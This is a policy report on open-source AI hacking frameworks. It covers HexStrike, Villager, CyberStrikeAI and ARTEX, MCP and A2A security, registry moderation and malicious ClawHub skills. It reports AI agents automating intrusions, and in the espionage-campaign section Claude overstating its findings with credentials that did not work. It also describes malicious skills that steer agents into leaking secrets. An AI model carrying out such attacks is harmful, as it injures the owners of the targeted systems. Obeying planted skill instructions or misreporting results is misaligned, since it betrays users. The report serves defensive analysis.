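HexStrike AI, which appeared on GitHub in 2025, is an MCP server that offers a model more than 150 security tools. Users supply the model by connecting HexStrike to an AI application they already have, and Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) notes that any application with MCP support works. HexStrike's developer therefore cannot control which model people use, and a company that provides one of the models sees only part of what HexStrike does.

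Villager came out in July 2025 on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The AI security company Straiker traced it to a Chinese group called Cyberspike and described it as an AI-based successor to Cobalt Strike. It uses MCP to connect a model to standard penetration-testing programs, and anyone could install it with one command.

A developer using the name Ed1s0nZ uploaded the first code for CyberStrikeAI to GitHub on 8 November 2025. It is a more complete product than HexStrike, with its own dashboard. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, quotes the project's description of more than 100 integrated tools, predefined roles for different kinds of test, and a system of specialised skills. Like HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI can call its tools through MCP.

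Team Cymru believes that Ed1s0nZ, the developer of CyberStrikeAI, has some ties to the Chinese government. Ed1s0nZ shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for China's intelligence service and military. The developer also listed, and later deleted, an award from a vulnerability database that the intelligence service oversees. These contacts are not evidence that the state commissioned the tool. Security researchers in many countries submit flaws to national programmes and receive awards for doing so.

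### How strong the evidence of abuse is

By the end of 2026, it was clear that attackers used frameworks of this kind. However, the evidence is stronger for some frameworks than for others, and some of the early alarm was based on little evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Framework | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on criminal forums | HexStrike AI | Criminals knew about it and wanted to try it | Whether it worked for them |
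| Download counts | Villager | Many copies left the registry | Who took them, and why |
| The framework on an attacker's server | CyberStrikeAI | An attacker had it running during a campaign | How many of the break-ins depended on it |
| Investigation of a victim's network | CyberStrikeAI | Attackers used it in a real intrusion | How common such intrusions are |

The security company Check Point reported the forum posts in September 2025. Citrix had just disclosed flaws in its NetScaler network devices, and within hours people on criminal forums were discussing using HexStrike to exploit them. Some claimed to have succeeded, but people on these forums exaggerate to win customers or status, and the posts did not link HexStrike to a particular victim. Better evidence came in December 2026, when CISA named HexStrike among the frameworks it had observed attackers using, although it did not say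 how many incidents involved each one.

Straiker reported about 10,000 downloads of Villager in two months. This is weaker evidence than the forum posts, because downloads do not even show an intention to attack anyone. PyPI's counts include automatic downloads by mirror sites and security scanners, and one person may install the same package many times. CISA's omission of Villager means little, because its list gives only examples.

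The evidence for CyberStrikeAI begins with a campaign that Amazon's threat intelligence team described in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills and a financial motive broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. These firewalls stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon found that the attacker used commercial AI services to work at this scale and got in through weak credentials rather than flaws in the firewalls. When the attacker met better defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

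Team Cymru then examined an internet address that Amazon had shared. The server there identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI, and traffic records showed it communicating with a FortiGate device. Team Cymru last saw the framework there on 30 January, in the middle of the campaign. The attacker therefore very likely used CyberStrikeAI, but one server's traffic cannot show how many of the 600 devices the framework helped compromise.

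Team Cymru also found 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, many of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. It interpreted the increase as a sign of growing danger. But all except the server Amazon had identified could equally belong to testers, since a legitimate user's server would be identifiable in the same way.

Without CyberStrikeAI, the attacker would still have had the commercial AI services and many firewalls with weak passwords to target, and simpler programs can also try passwords in bulk. The campaign might have been slower or smaller. Stronger credentials and a second login factor would have protected the firewalls' owners more than any restriction on the framework.

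The clearest evidence that attackers used CyberStrikeAI inside victims' networks came from the security company Kaspersky in November 2026. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that Kaspersky investigated attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after gaining access, and progressed from reconnaissance to control of an entire network domain.

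### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic had better records than any of these investigators when it disclosed the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in November 2025, because the attackers' requests went through its own model. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

The report also describes how Claude often overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. This was in 2025, and the models available a year later are far more capable.

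Anthropic investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified organisations the group had attacked, and shared information with the authorities. The group had connected Claude to commodity tools that were already public, and Anthropic had no control over those tools.

If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the bans affected almost nobody except the attackers, as did the takedowns of cracked Cobalt Strike servers. But the bans came too late for some targets, and a state-sponsored group can open new accounts or move to an open-weight model. How much the bans prevented depends on whether this group did so, which Anthropic's report does not establish.

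The group also had to write its own framework, whereas later attackers could download one such as PentAGI. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI running on servers anyone could reach over the internet. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

Open-source AI attack frameworks were a niche concern until a developer calling themselves Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. A user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent then divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX works with various models, and users can add tools through MCP. It was meant for authorised testing, but Cisco Talos cites reports of its use in criminal and targeted intrusions within weeks of release.

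In October, the developer Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub. *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer's statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that future versions would be closed-source and that the public version would get no more updates.

ARTEX remained easy to find. On 9 November, TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers had found over 1,400 exposed ARTEX installations, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. Many of these installations may predate the withdrawal, but *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) reported that several people were still distributing the code on GitHub later that month. Cisco Talos judges that the copies and forks "almost certainly" helped different groups of attackers to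 adopt ARTEX.

Attacks continued to spread after the withdrawal. In late November Microsoft said that prominent state-backed Chinese groups were now using ARTEX, Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. By then CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators, though it declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Incident response firms reported 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Those figures cover all breaches, so the frameworks may account for only part of the increase.

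The withdrawal may still have had some effect, because ARTEX might have spread even faster if Autumn-27 had continued to improve it in public. But the case shows that an author who withdraws a popular framework three months after release should not expect attacks with it to stop.

According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once, but do not change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. If a restriction did keep such a framework from an attacker, the attack might still happen, but more slowly and against fewer victims, which would give defenders more time to respond.

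### ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

Before these attacks, in late September 2026, the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI from its original developer. On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately and had permanently removed the project from GitHub. It said a closed version with more features would be available only to verified enterprises, as part of one of its commercial products.

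ThreatBook said it ended the free version because attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. The timing supports this explanation, since Italian and Swiss authorities warned of such attacks that same week. But the abuse was not new, as Team Cymru had linked CyberStrikeAI to the FortiGate campaign months before ThreatBook bought the tool. ThreatBook also stood to gain commercially, because its paid product would have one fewer competitor. Both motives may have played a part, but the effect on attackers is the same whichever was stronger.

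ThreatBook could delete the original repository, but not other people's copies. Before the removal, CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub, according to The Hacker News, which found independent forks still online four days after the announcement. GitHub does not delete public forks when an owner deletes the original, and its policy allows dual-use code. The number of forks is only a rough guide to how many copies survive, because many people fork a project and never touch it again, while others download the code without forking it.

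ThreatBook also could not easily go to court, as Fortra did. Open-source licences generally let people keep using and sharing a version they already have, even if its owner stops offering it. Distributing an old copy of CyberStrikeAI therefore probably doesn't infringe copyright, and ThreatBook has no simple way to tell a provider which copies are illegitimate. It could only warn users to question the safety and reliability of forks.

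That warning may influence defenders more than attackers. A company's security team often needs approval for the software it runs, and a fork from an unknown account is hard to approve. Intruders need no approval, though careful ones will also worry about hidden malware. The withdrawal blocked everyone who used the official page, so it could affect attackers and defenders differently only if one group found substitutes more often. As an invented example, if 95% of attackers moved to a fork or another framework and 85% of defenders found a replacement, the withdrawal would have prevented 5% of attackers' use and 15% of defenders' use.

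The closed version could reverse that result if most defenders are verified enterprises that can pay for it. It does not help students, volunteers and independent testers, who have the same trouble getting Cobalt Strike. Nobody has published figures on where CyberStrikeAI's users went, so it is unclear which group lost more.

Forks also become less useful with age unless somebody fixes bugs, keeps up with new models and adds new tools, and few of the people who copied CyberStrikeAI are likely to do this. The withdrawal may therefore matter more after a year or two than it did in the first week. But attackers can turn to HexStrike, PentAGI or a copy of ARTEX instead. And as models get better at programming, one person with an AI agent may be able to maintain a fork that once needed a team.

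A lack of skill currently holds many criminals back. Ian Gray of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, that the frameworks are free but criminals are still working out how to run them. People on Russian-language forums ask for tutors and offer to work without pay in order to learn, so a surviving fork is not yet a working substitute for them.

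Gray expects hosted services to appear that would run a framework for anyone who pays. These services would let far more people carry out such attacks, but they would also need servers, payment channels and a way to attract customers, all of which investigators could find. The police could then go after the operators, much as they went after the servers running cracked Cobalt Strike, without having to take the code away from the testers who use it.

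## The Model Context Protocol and its official registry

HexStrike AI and Villager use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI models to attack tools, but many ordinary products use it too. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog (2025), by December 2025 MCP software development kits were being downloaded more than 97 million times a month and about 10,000 servers were active. Restricting attackers through the protocol itself would be difficult, because its messages do not contain the facts that distinguish a tester from an intruder, and anyone can implement it without permission. The official registry can remove a listing, but the program itself is hosted on another site. The checks that do favour defenders mostly depend on somebody hosting the tool, because people who run it on their own computers can remove the checks.

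### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a penetration tester asks an AI application to scan a customer's web server, and the application can connect to an MCP server that runs a port scanner. The MCP server may be a program that the application starts on the tester's computer, or a remote service.

Until July 2026, the application and the server opened a connection with a handshake, and a remote server could treat everything that followed as one session. The revision of 28 July removed both the handshake and the session, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The application now includes the protocol version and a list of its capabilities in every request, so that the server can interpret each one on its own.

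| Step | What it conveys | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (optional) | The server's name, features and supported versions | Proof of who runs the server |
| Listing of tools | Each tool's name, description and input format | Proof that the description is true |
| The model's choice | A tool and its inputs, which the model passes to the application | The user's reason for wanting the scan |
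| Call | The tool's name and inputs, such as the address to scan | Who owns the target, and whether they agreed |
| Result | The open ports, or an error | What the user will do with them |

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these steps, lets the model choose which tool to call but recommends that a person always be able to refuse the call. It also recommends that the application show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The tester could then stop a call if the agent had picked the wrong address, but an intruder would approve it.

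Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the application and the server each report their own name, nobody verifies it, and developers should not base security decisions on it. An attack framework could therefore present itself as a hospital's compliance scanner. A server can pause a call to ask the user for more information, so a scanning server could request the reference number of a signed contract, but it could check the answer only against records it had obtained some other way.

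MCP's removal of sessions also affects detection. In the 2025 espionage campaign, only the sustained pattern of requests exposed the attackers. An MCP server must now process each request independently, so an operator who wants to see such a pattern has to link requests another way, for example through users' login tokens or the protocol's optional tracing fields.

The July revision helps network defenders by letting a server's developer mark an input so that the application copies its value into the header of the web request. A company's proxy can then read the value without opening the rest of the request. If a hosted scanner's developer marked the target address, a company could block its own agents from scanning anything outside its network. Applications that use a local server may ignore the mark, and an attacker's network has no such proxy.

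### What authorisation proves

MCP has an authorisation system for remote servers, built on OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Supporting it is optional, as the Model Context Protocol's documentation makes clear, and local servers should take their credentials from the computer they run on instead. Where a remote server does use it, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

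1. The application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the application to the service that issues tokens.
2. The application opens that service in a browser, where the user signs in and approves the access.
3. The service issues a token that is valid for that one MCP server.
4. The application sends the token with every later request, and the server checks it each time.

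A token can carry *scopes*, which are named permissions, such as permission to read files but not change them. If a task needs more permissions, the server can refuse the call and list the scopes required, and the application can then ask the user for approval. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the server may also apply its own rules after checking the token.

This suits a file store, because the person who approves the access usually owns the files or has a right to them. With a port scanner, the user can approve only access to the scanner, and the machine being scanned belongs to somebody who takes no part in the exchange. A valid token with the right scope shows that an account may run scans, but not that it may scan a given address.

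### Why an annotation is only a hint

A server's author can describe each tool with *annotations*. Four of them are yes-or-no statements of whether the tool changes anything, whether those changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. An application can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If the author leaves them out, the application should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and deals with outside parties.

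While the protocol's designers were still reviewing the idea of tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, wondered how an application could use a flag that it had no reason to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), the maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint, which applications must distrust unless they trust the server. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to get it from network controls or from a sandbox, which confines what a program can reach.

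Even honest annotations reveal little about dual use. A port scanner's developer could truthfully label it read-only, since a scan normally changes nothing on the target, and an application that trusted the developer might then run it without asking the user to confirm. A program that deletes old backups would get a warning. The hints mainly concern risks to the user, not to the people an intruder might use the tool against.

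In March 2026 the maintainers were considering five proposals for new annotations or similar features. Several were meant to show when an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out, a combination that lets a hostile web page trick it into leaking secrets. These features would help defenders use agents safely, provided applications acted on them. At the time, no MCP application let users filter tools by the existing annotations.

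### Agent2Agent and the foundation behind both standards

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an *agent card* that describes what it can do and how to reach it, so that other agents can send it tasks. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

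A2A goes further than MCP on identity because a publisher can sign an agent card. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that the signature lets a reader detect tampering, but the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. Cards describe skills only through names, tags and examples, so a card advertising security testing does not identify whom the agent will test or for whom.

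An A2A agent can pause a task until somebody supplies a credential or approves the next step. If another agent delegated the task, that agent can pass the request back up the chain. A question about permission could then reach the one person who knows the answer, who may be several agents away from the scanner. But the agent that runs the scan still has to trust the answer it receives.

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, which created MCP, donated it in December 2025 and founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A followed on 17 August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, and leaves technical decisions to each project.

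Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have final authority over MCP and can veto any decision. Six Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. They serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat, according to the Model Context Protocol's governance page. Employers may still have some influence, since Delimarsky works for Anthropic, and Clare Liguori, whom the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) announced as a Core Maintainer in April, works for Amazon Web Services.

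The maintainers could require every call to carry proof of the target's consent, but they could not make attackers comply. The project publishes its code and specification under an open licence, so anyone could delete the requirement or keep using an older version. The change would bind only people who wanted their software to meet the official standard.

### What the official registry stores

The Model Context Protocol's launch post (2025) introduced the official registry in September 2025, and the registry still carried a "preview" label in July 2026. Each entry is a small file with a server's name, a description, where to get the program and how to start it. The program itself stays on a package registry such as npm or PyPI, or on the developer's own server if it is a remote service.

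The maintainers expect most AI applications to get these entries through marketplaces and other *subregistries*. These copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings or security checks, or select which ones to list. A company can run a private subregistry that offers its staff only approved tools, which gives it real control over its own agents but not over anyone else's.

The official registry checks publishers' names against GitHub accounts or web domains, but this check has had flaws. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes one involving container images, which are ready-to-run packages of software. When the site hosting an image rejected a lookup because of too many requests, the registry accepted the listing without checking that the image matched the listed name.

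Removing a tool's entry from the registry has little effect on the tool's availability. The maintainers set the entry's status to "deleted" but usually leave it readable, and each subregistry decides whether to drop its own copy. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), publishers irrevocably place their entries in the public domain, so a subregistry may keep a deleted entry. The package also remains on npm or PyPI unless those sites remove it. The Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore advises people who find a malicious server to report it to the package registry as well as to the MCP project.

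Deleting an entry makes a tool harder to discover for people who rely on a marketplace that honours the deletion, but it does not stop anyone who already knows the tool's name. Someone who searched the deleted entries might even find a removed attack tool more easily.

### "Hacking tools" in the moderation policy

The Model Context Protocol's moderation policy describes the registry as "quite permissive". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but keep servers that are merely buggy or insecure. Their examples of illegal content are "obscene content, copyright violations, and hacking tools". The same page warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because volunteers run the registry and rely on other sites for closer checks.

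The policy does not define "hacking tool". Read literally, the term could cover a port scanner, a password cracker and any program that runs exploits, which would exclude much of what penetration testers use. A narrower reading fits the rest of the policy better, because the maintainers remove obscene content but keep adult content. This suggests that they have legal categories in mind and would remove only illegal hacking tools. The maintainers have not said so, and a publisher can't be sure.

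The rules on malware are clearer and stricter. The policy excludes it "regardless of intentions", and the terms of service forbid sharing it even for research. A stricter rule than GitHub has for code repositories makes sense here, as it does on npm, because people use the registry to install programs.

Security tools appear in the wider MCP market. The independent directory Claude Marketplaces lists *mcp-virustotal*, a threat intelligence server, as active in the official registry. It also lists Pentest MCP, which connects a model to the Nmap scanner, password crackers and other testing programs. A second directory, Glama, has a *Penetration Testing* category for such servers.

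It is unclear whether the official registry lists any server built for offensive work. A listing would not prove that the maintainers allow such servers, because they admit they have not yet removed some content that breaks the rules. If a server is missing, the maintainers did not necessarily remove it, since its developer may never have submitted it.

Testers do not need the registry. Kali Linux, a free operating system for penetration testing, offers an MCP server for the Metasploit exploit collection and another that lets a model run terminal commands. A Kali user can install either with one command. The first is 104 kilobytes (Kali Linux, *metasploitmcp*) and the second is 56 kilobytes (Kali Linux, *mcp-kali-server*). The programs that do the scanning and exploiting come separately, so these packages contain little besides the connection to the model. A competent programmer who couldn't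 find one could probably write a replacement in a day, and a current AI model could do it faster.

### What the law counts as a hacking tool

The main international rule on such tools is Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that countries began signing in Budapest in 2001. It asks member states to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess certain computer programs, and it narrows the offence in three ways:

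- Somebody must have designed or adapted the program primarily to commit offences such as illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems.
- The accused must act without right and intend that someone use the program for such an offence.
- The article imposes no liability where the purpose is not criminal, and it names the authorised testing or protection of a computer system as an example.

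The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also rejected covering lawfully made programs whenever somebody misused them. They noted that the test they chose would usually exclude dual-use tools.

| Example of an MCP server | Under Article 6 | Under a literal ban on "hacking tools" |
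|---|---|---|
| A port scanner | Not covered | Possibly banned |
| An exploit toolkit made for testers | Usually not covered | Banned |
| The same toolkit on an intruder's computer | Usually not covered, though the break-in is a crime | Banned |
| A program made to steal bank logins, supplied to thieves | Covered | Banned |

A literal ban would therefore remove several lawful tools to exclude one that the treaty already addresses. Moderators could partly apply the treaty's design test by looking at what a program does and how its author advertises it, but not the test of intent, because a registry entry contains no information about the people who will download the program.

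Britain's offence is wider than the treaty's because a supplier need not intend any crime. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read a similar law narrowly in 2009. It held that a program's maker must have written or altered it with criminal use in mind, and that this intention must be outwardly visible, so the program's suitability for crime was not enough.

California law governs the registry's terms of service. The United States has no general federal ban on hacking tools, though it has some narrower prohibitions, for example on devices made for secret wiretapping. When it ratified the treaty, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs for interfering with data or systems.

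A private registry is free to refuse lawful tools. But if the maintainers mean to remove only illegal ones, they could say "programs designed or adapted primarily for unlawful access", which would reassure testers. They moderate so little that they probably remove few tools under the present wording. The wording is more likely to deter careful publishers who read the policy, while careless or hostile ones publish anyway.

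### Anthropic's directory and GitHub's registry

Anthropic reviews servers before it lists them in the directory for its Claude applications. The rules it published in 2025 required accurate annotations, a privacy policy and a way to get support, and excluded servers that would help people violate Anthropic's usage policy. Developers also had to control the web services that their servers connect to. Meeting this last requirement shows that a developer is entitled to offer a service, but a scanner's user could still aim it at someone else's network.

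GitHub's MCP registry relies more on the publisher's reputation. GitHub launched it with servers from established software companies such as Dynatrace and HashiCorp, along with one of its own. Choosing servers this way probably keeps out anonymous attack frameworks, but it may also exclude good tools by unknown testers.

Both companies can exclude a server far more reliably than the official registry can, because they review each server before listing it. Review also makes annotations somewhat more trustworthy, since someone other than the author has had a chance to check them. This mainly benefits defenders who might otherwise install a malicious tool. An attacker who can't find a framework in either list can install it from a package registry, and Claude users can connect servers that are not in Anthropic's directory. So in the test for differential restriction, *s*, the share who find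 a substitute, stays high.

### Checks that could favour defenders

Verified publishing helps defenders get the genuine program instead of an impostor's. Someone who modifies a copy normally cannot publish it under the original name, but they can still run it on their own computer without publishing it.

Agent identity is useful when another party decides whether to let an agent in. A company could give its testing agents signed credentials and admit only those agents to its internal tools. This would keep out a modified agent that lacked the key, but not a thief who had copied it. A port scanner works without credentials, so lacking an identity does not stop it.

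Pentest MCP shows that logs and narrow permissions can work together. Claude Marketplaces' *Pentest* reproduces its documentation, which describes a workflow from October 2026. Before any scan, the operator registers an engagement with a reference to the signed authorisation, the addresses to include and exclude, and the permitted hours. The server blocks any scan outside those limits before the scanner starts, and it logs each active tool call. A separate plan can limit the agent to named tools.

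For remote use, Pentest MCP has separate scopes for reading results, editing engagements and running scanners. The scanner scope stays off until the operator enables it. A firm could let a junior analyst or an outside auditor read the evidence without letting them run scans, and could later use the records to show a client what the agent did.

The developer acknowledges that the target check is incomplete, because redirects and third-party scanning scripts can send traffic elsewhere. A larger weakness is that the operator supplies the authorisation details. An intruder who enters a false contract number and the victim's address gets the same permission as an honest tester, without modifying the program.

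An intruder who modifies a local copy can delete the engagement check, grant the agent every scope and turn off the records. The victim may still notice the activity, as the competing firm noticed Scott Moulton's scan in 1999, and any logs it keeps can help to trace the attack. Those logs do not depend on MCP.

A hosted scanner can do better by requiring users to prove they control the target. The service gives the user a random code to publish in the domain's DNS records or in a file on the website, and runs the scan only if it finds the code there. The official registry uses similar challenges to verify publishers' domains, and one hosted testing service in Glama's list includes domain verification.

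This is one of the few checks that require something an attacker usually lacks. A stranger can lie about having a contract but can't normally edit the victim's domain records. But an intruder who already controls the website can post the code, and a consultant with written permission may have to wait for the client to post it. Controlling a domain may also not be enough to authorize testing, because the machine behind it can belong to a hosting company with its own rules on testing. Many internal machines have no public domain, so they need a different form of proof.

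Running the scanner's code locally avoids the check, so the check's effect depends on whether the hosted service offers anything that a local copy does not. Suppose the check rejects 95% of attackers and 10% of defenders, and 95% of those rejected can use a free local scanner instead. The check then prevents 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of attackers' use and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of defenders' use. For basic port scanning, the real figures may be even lower because Nmap is free.

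Now suppose the service includes a private collection of exploits or a model that nobody can download, so that only 30% of rejected users find something as good. The same check then prevents 66.5% of attackers' use and 7% of defenders' use. It distinguishes the two groups no better than before, but rejected attackers are now much less likely to find an equally good alternative.

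## ClawHub and other skill marketplaces

Skills are instructions that an agent follows to do a job, unlike MCP servers, which give it tools. Developers share skills through marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Attackers flooded ClawHub with malicious skills in early 2026, and it responded by scanning skills automatically. The scans partly protect people who install skills, but they also flag many harmless ones. They do little to stop skills that work as described and help their users attack other people. ClawHub has a rule for such skills, but how it applies depends heavily on how the publisher describes them.

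### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill's folder must contain SKILL.md, a text file that starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Scripts, reference documents and other files are optional. The user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. The agent first reads only the header. If a task seems to match the description, it reads the full instructions, and it opens other files or runs scripts only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have many skills available without reading all of them in full for every task.

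The scripts run with whatever access the agent already has, which may include the user's files, passwords and network connection. The header has an optional field that looks like a list of permissions but doesn't restrict anything. Pandey and colleagues explain that the field lists tools the agent may use without asking, and that at least one major agent can still use unlisted tools. Of the 6,061 skills with readable headers that they examined, 770 used the field, and 59% of those listed less than the skill could do.

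Instructions in prose are harder to check than code. A scanner can search a script for commands that read passwords or contact another computer, but the same request can be written in prose in many ways, and its effect depends on how a model interprets it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 84% of the harmful elements of malicious skills in the instruction file, SKILL.md, and 8.5% in executable code. Most research on attacks through skills has also concentrated on the instructions, so *MalSkillBench* (2026) warns that threats in the bundled scripts are comparatively under-studied.

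Harmless prose can also look suspicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* describes a skill containing the instruction "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3". The instruction only moved a task to its next step, but a scanner classified it as an attempt to avoid asking for consent.

### The malicious skills of early 2026

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and examined 2,857 skills. The marketplace had more than 30,000 by March, and the November study of detectors collected 85,130.

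To publish a skill, a developer needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. On 1 February Koi disclosed that 341 of the skills it had audited (12%) were malicious, and the campaign became known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The malicious skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

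By 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. A separate count found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *ASTELD* (2026) credits that count to the security company Bitdefender, while Koc and colleagues credit it to Koi. The one-week rule had delayed the attackers only briefly, and until they acted, their accounts looked like those of any other new publisher.

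ClawHub then added scanning in stages. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes an early version that checked skills after publication, using VirusTotal, which compares files with known malware, and a code analyser that used a language model. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G., alongside ClawHub's own, ClawScan.

ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. A skill that runs commands or uses passwords can pass if that power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". ClawHub therefore reports a skill's power separately from its advice on whether to install it. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can also hide a listing, hold back a publisher's new releases or ban an account, and it can lift a hold if the scanner was wrong.

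Among other marketplaces, skills.sh shows audits by three outside companies. The detector study lists no scanner for SkillsMP, a much larger index, but Pandey and colleagues note that SkillsMP's own documentation describes automated scanning at installation.

### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to almost half. At the high end, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* cites reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills have malicious behaviour or security issues. Three other studies give widely different figures: *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026); the security company Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026); and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026).

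| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, December 2025 | Any of 14 types of vulnerability, found by fixed rules and language models | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour seen in a test run and confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
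| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub, early February 2026 | Critical security issues found by a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Same study | Same sample | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills from seven registries, about March 2026 | Malicious skills flagged by a scanner and confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | Skills that a model scored as suspicious or malicious | 338 (5.4%) |

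Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The 26.1% includes both skills that hide malicious commands and skills that don't specify which version of a library they use. In the same study, 5.2% of skills had more serious patterns that suggested malice. Skills for security work and authorised attacks had a vulnerability rate of 67.4%, because the detector flagged many of their normal functions as dangerous. Excluding them would lower the overall rate to 24.8%.

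The 157 confirmed cases came from a much stricter process. Liu, Chen and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each one in an isolated environment for up to a minute, with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two researchers independently judged 157 to be malicious. The team regards this as a minimum, because a short test triggers only part of what a skill can do.

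The figure may also be too high. When the detector study rechecked the 157 skills, it upheld 95 as malicious and reclassified 34 as benign. The rest were either risky without malicious intent or too ambiguous to judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that the marketplaces removed all 157 after receiving their report. The removals are weak confirmation, because an operator given a list of suspected malware has little reason to keep any of it.

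Duplicates inflate some counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates. The full count matters more to people browsing the marketplace, since each copy is another chance to install malware, while the count without duplicates gives a better idea of how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

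Koi and Snyk examined the same marketplace within days of each other, but Koi reported 341 malicious skills and Snyk reported 76. Snyk had not had time to review everything its scanners flagged, so its figure was not an estimate of the total. It also found that eight of the 76 were still available to install when it published its report.

Snyk found 1,467 skills with some kind of security issue, which can be as minor as reading untrusted web pages. Wang and colleagues misreport this figure as the number of malicious payloads Snyk documented.

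The most useful counts of malicious skills are those confirmed by hand. They range from about one skill in 50 on ClawHub during the attack to about one in 600 on the two marketplaces that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, which index skills from public GitHub repositories.

### How well the scanners work

Of the 400 malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 262 were in three registries that already claimed to check for them: 230 in ClawHub, 25 in Skills Directory and 7 in skills.sh. The scanners had missed some, but the study does not show how many others they had caught. ClawHub's rate of malicious skills was about 0.6%, similar to that of skills.rest, which the detector study lists as having no scanner. A large campaign had also targeted ClawHub, so the similar rates don't show that its scanning was useless.

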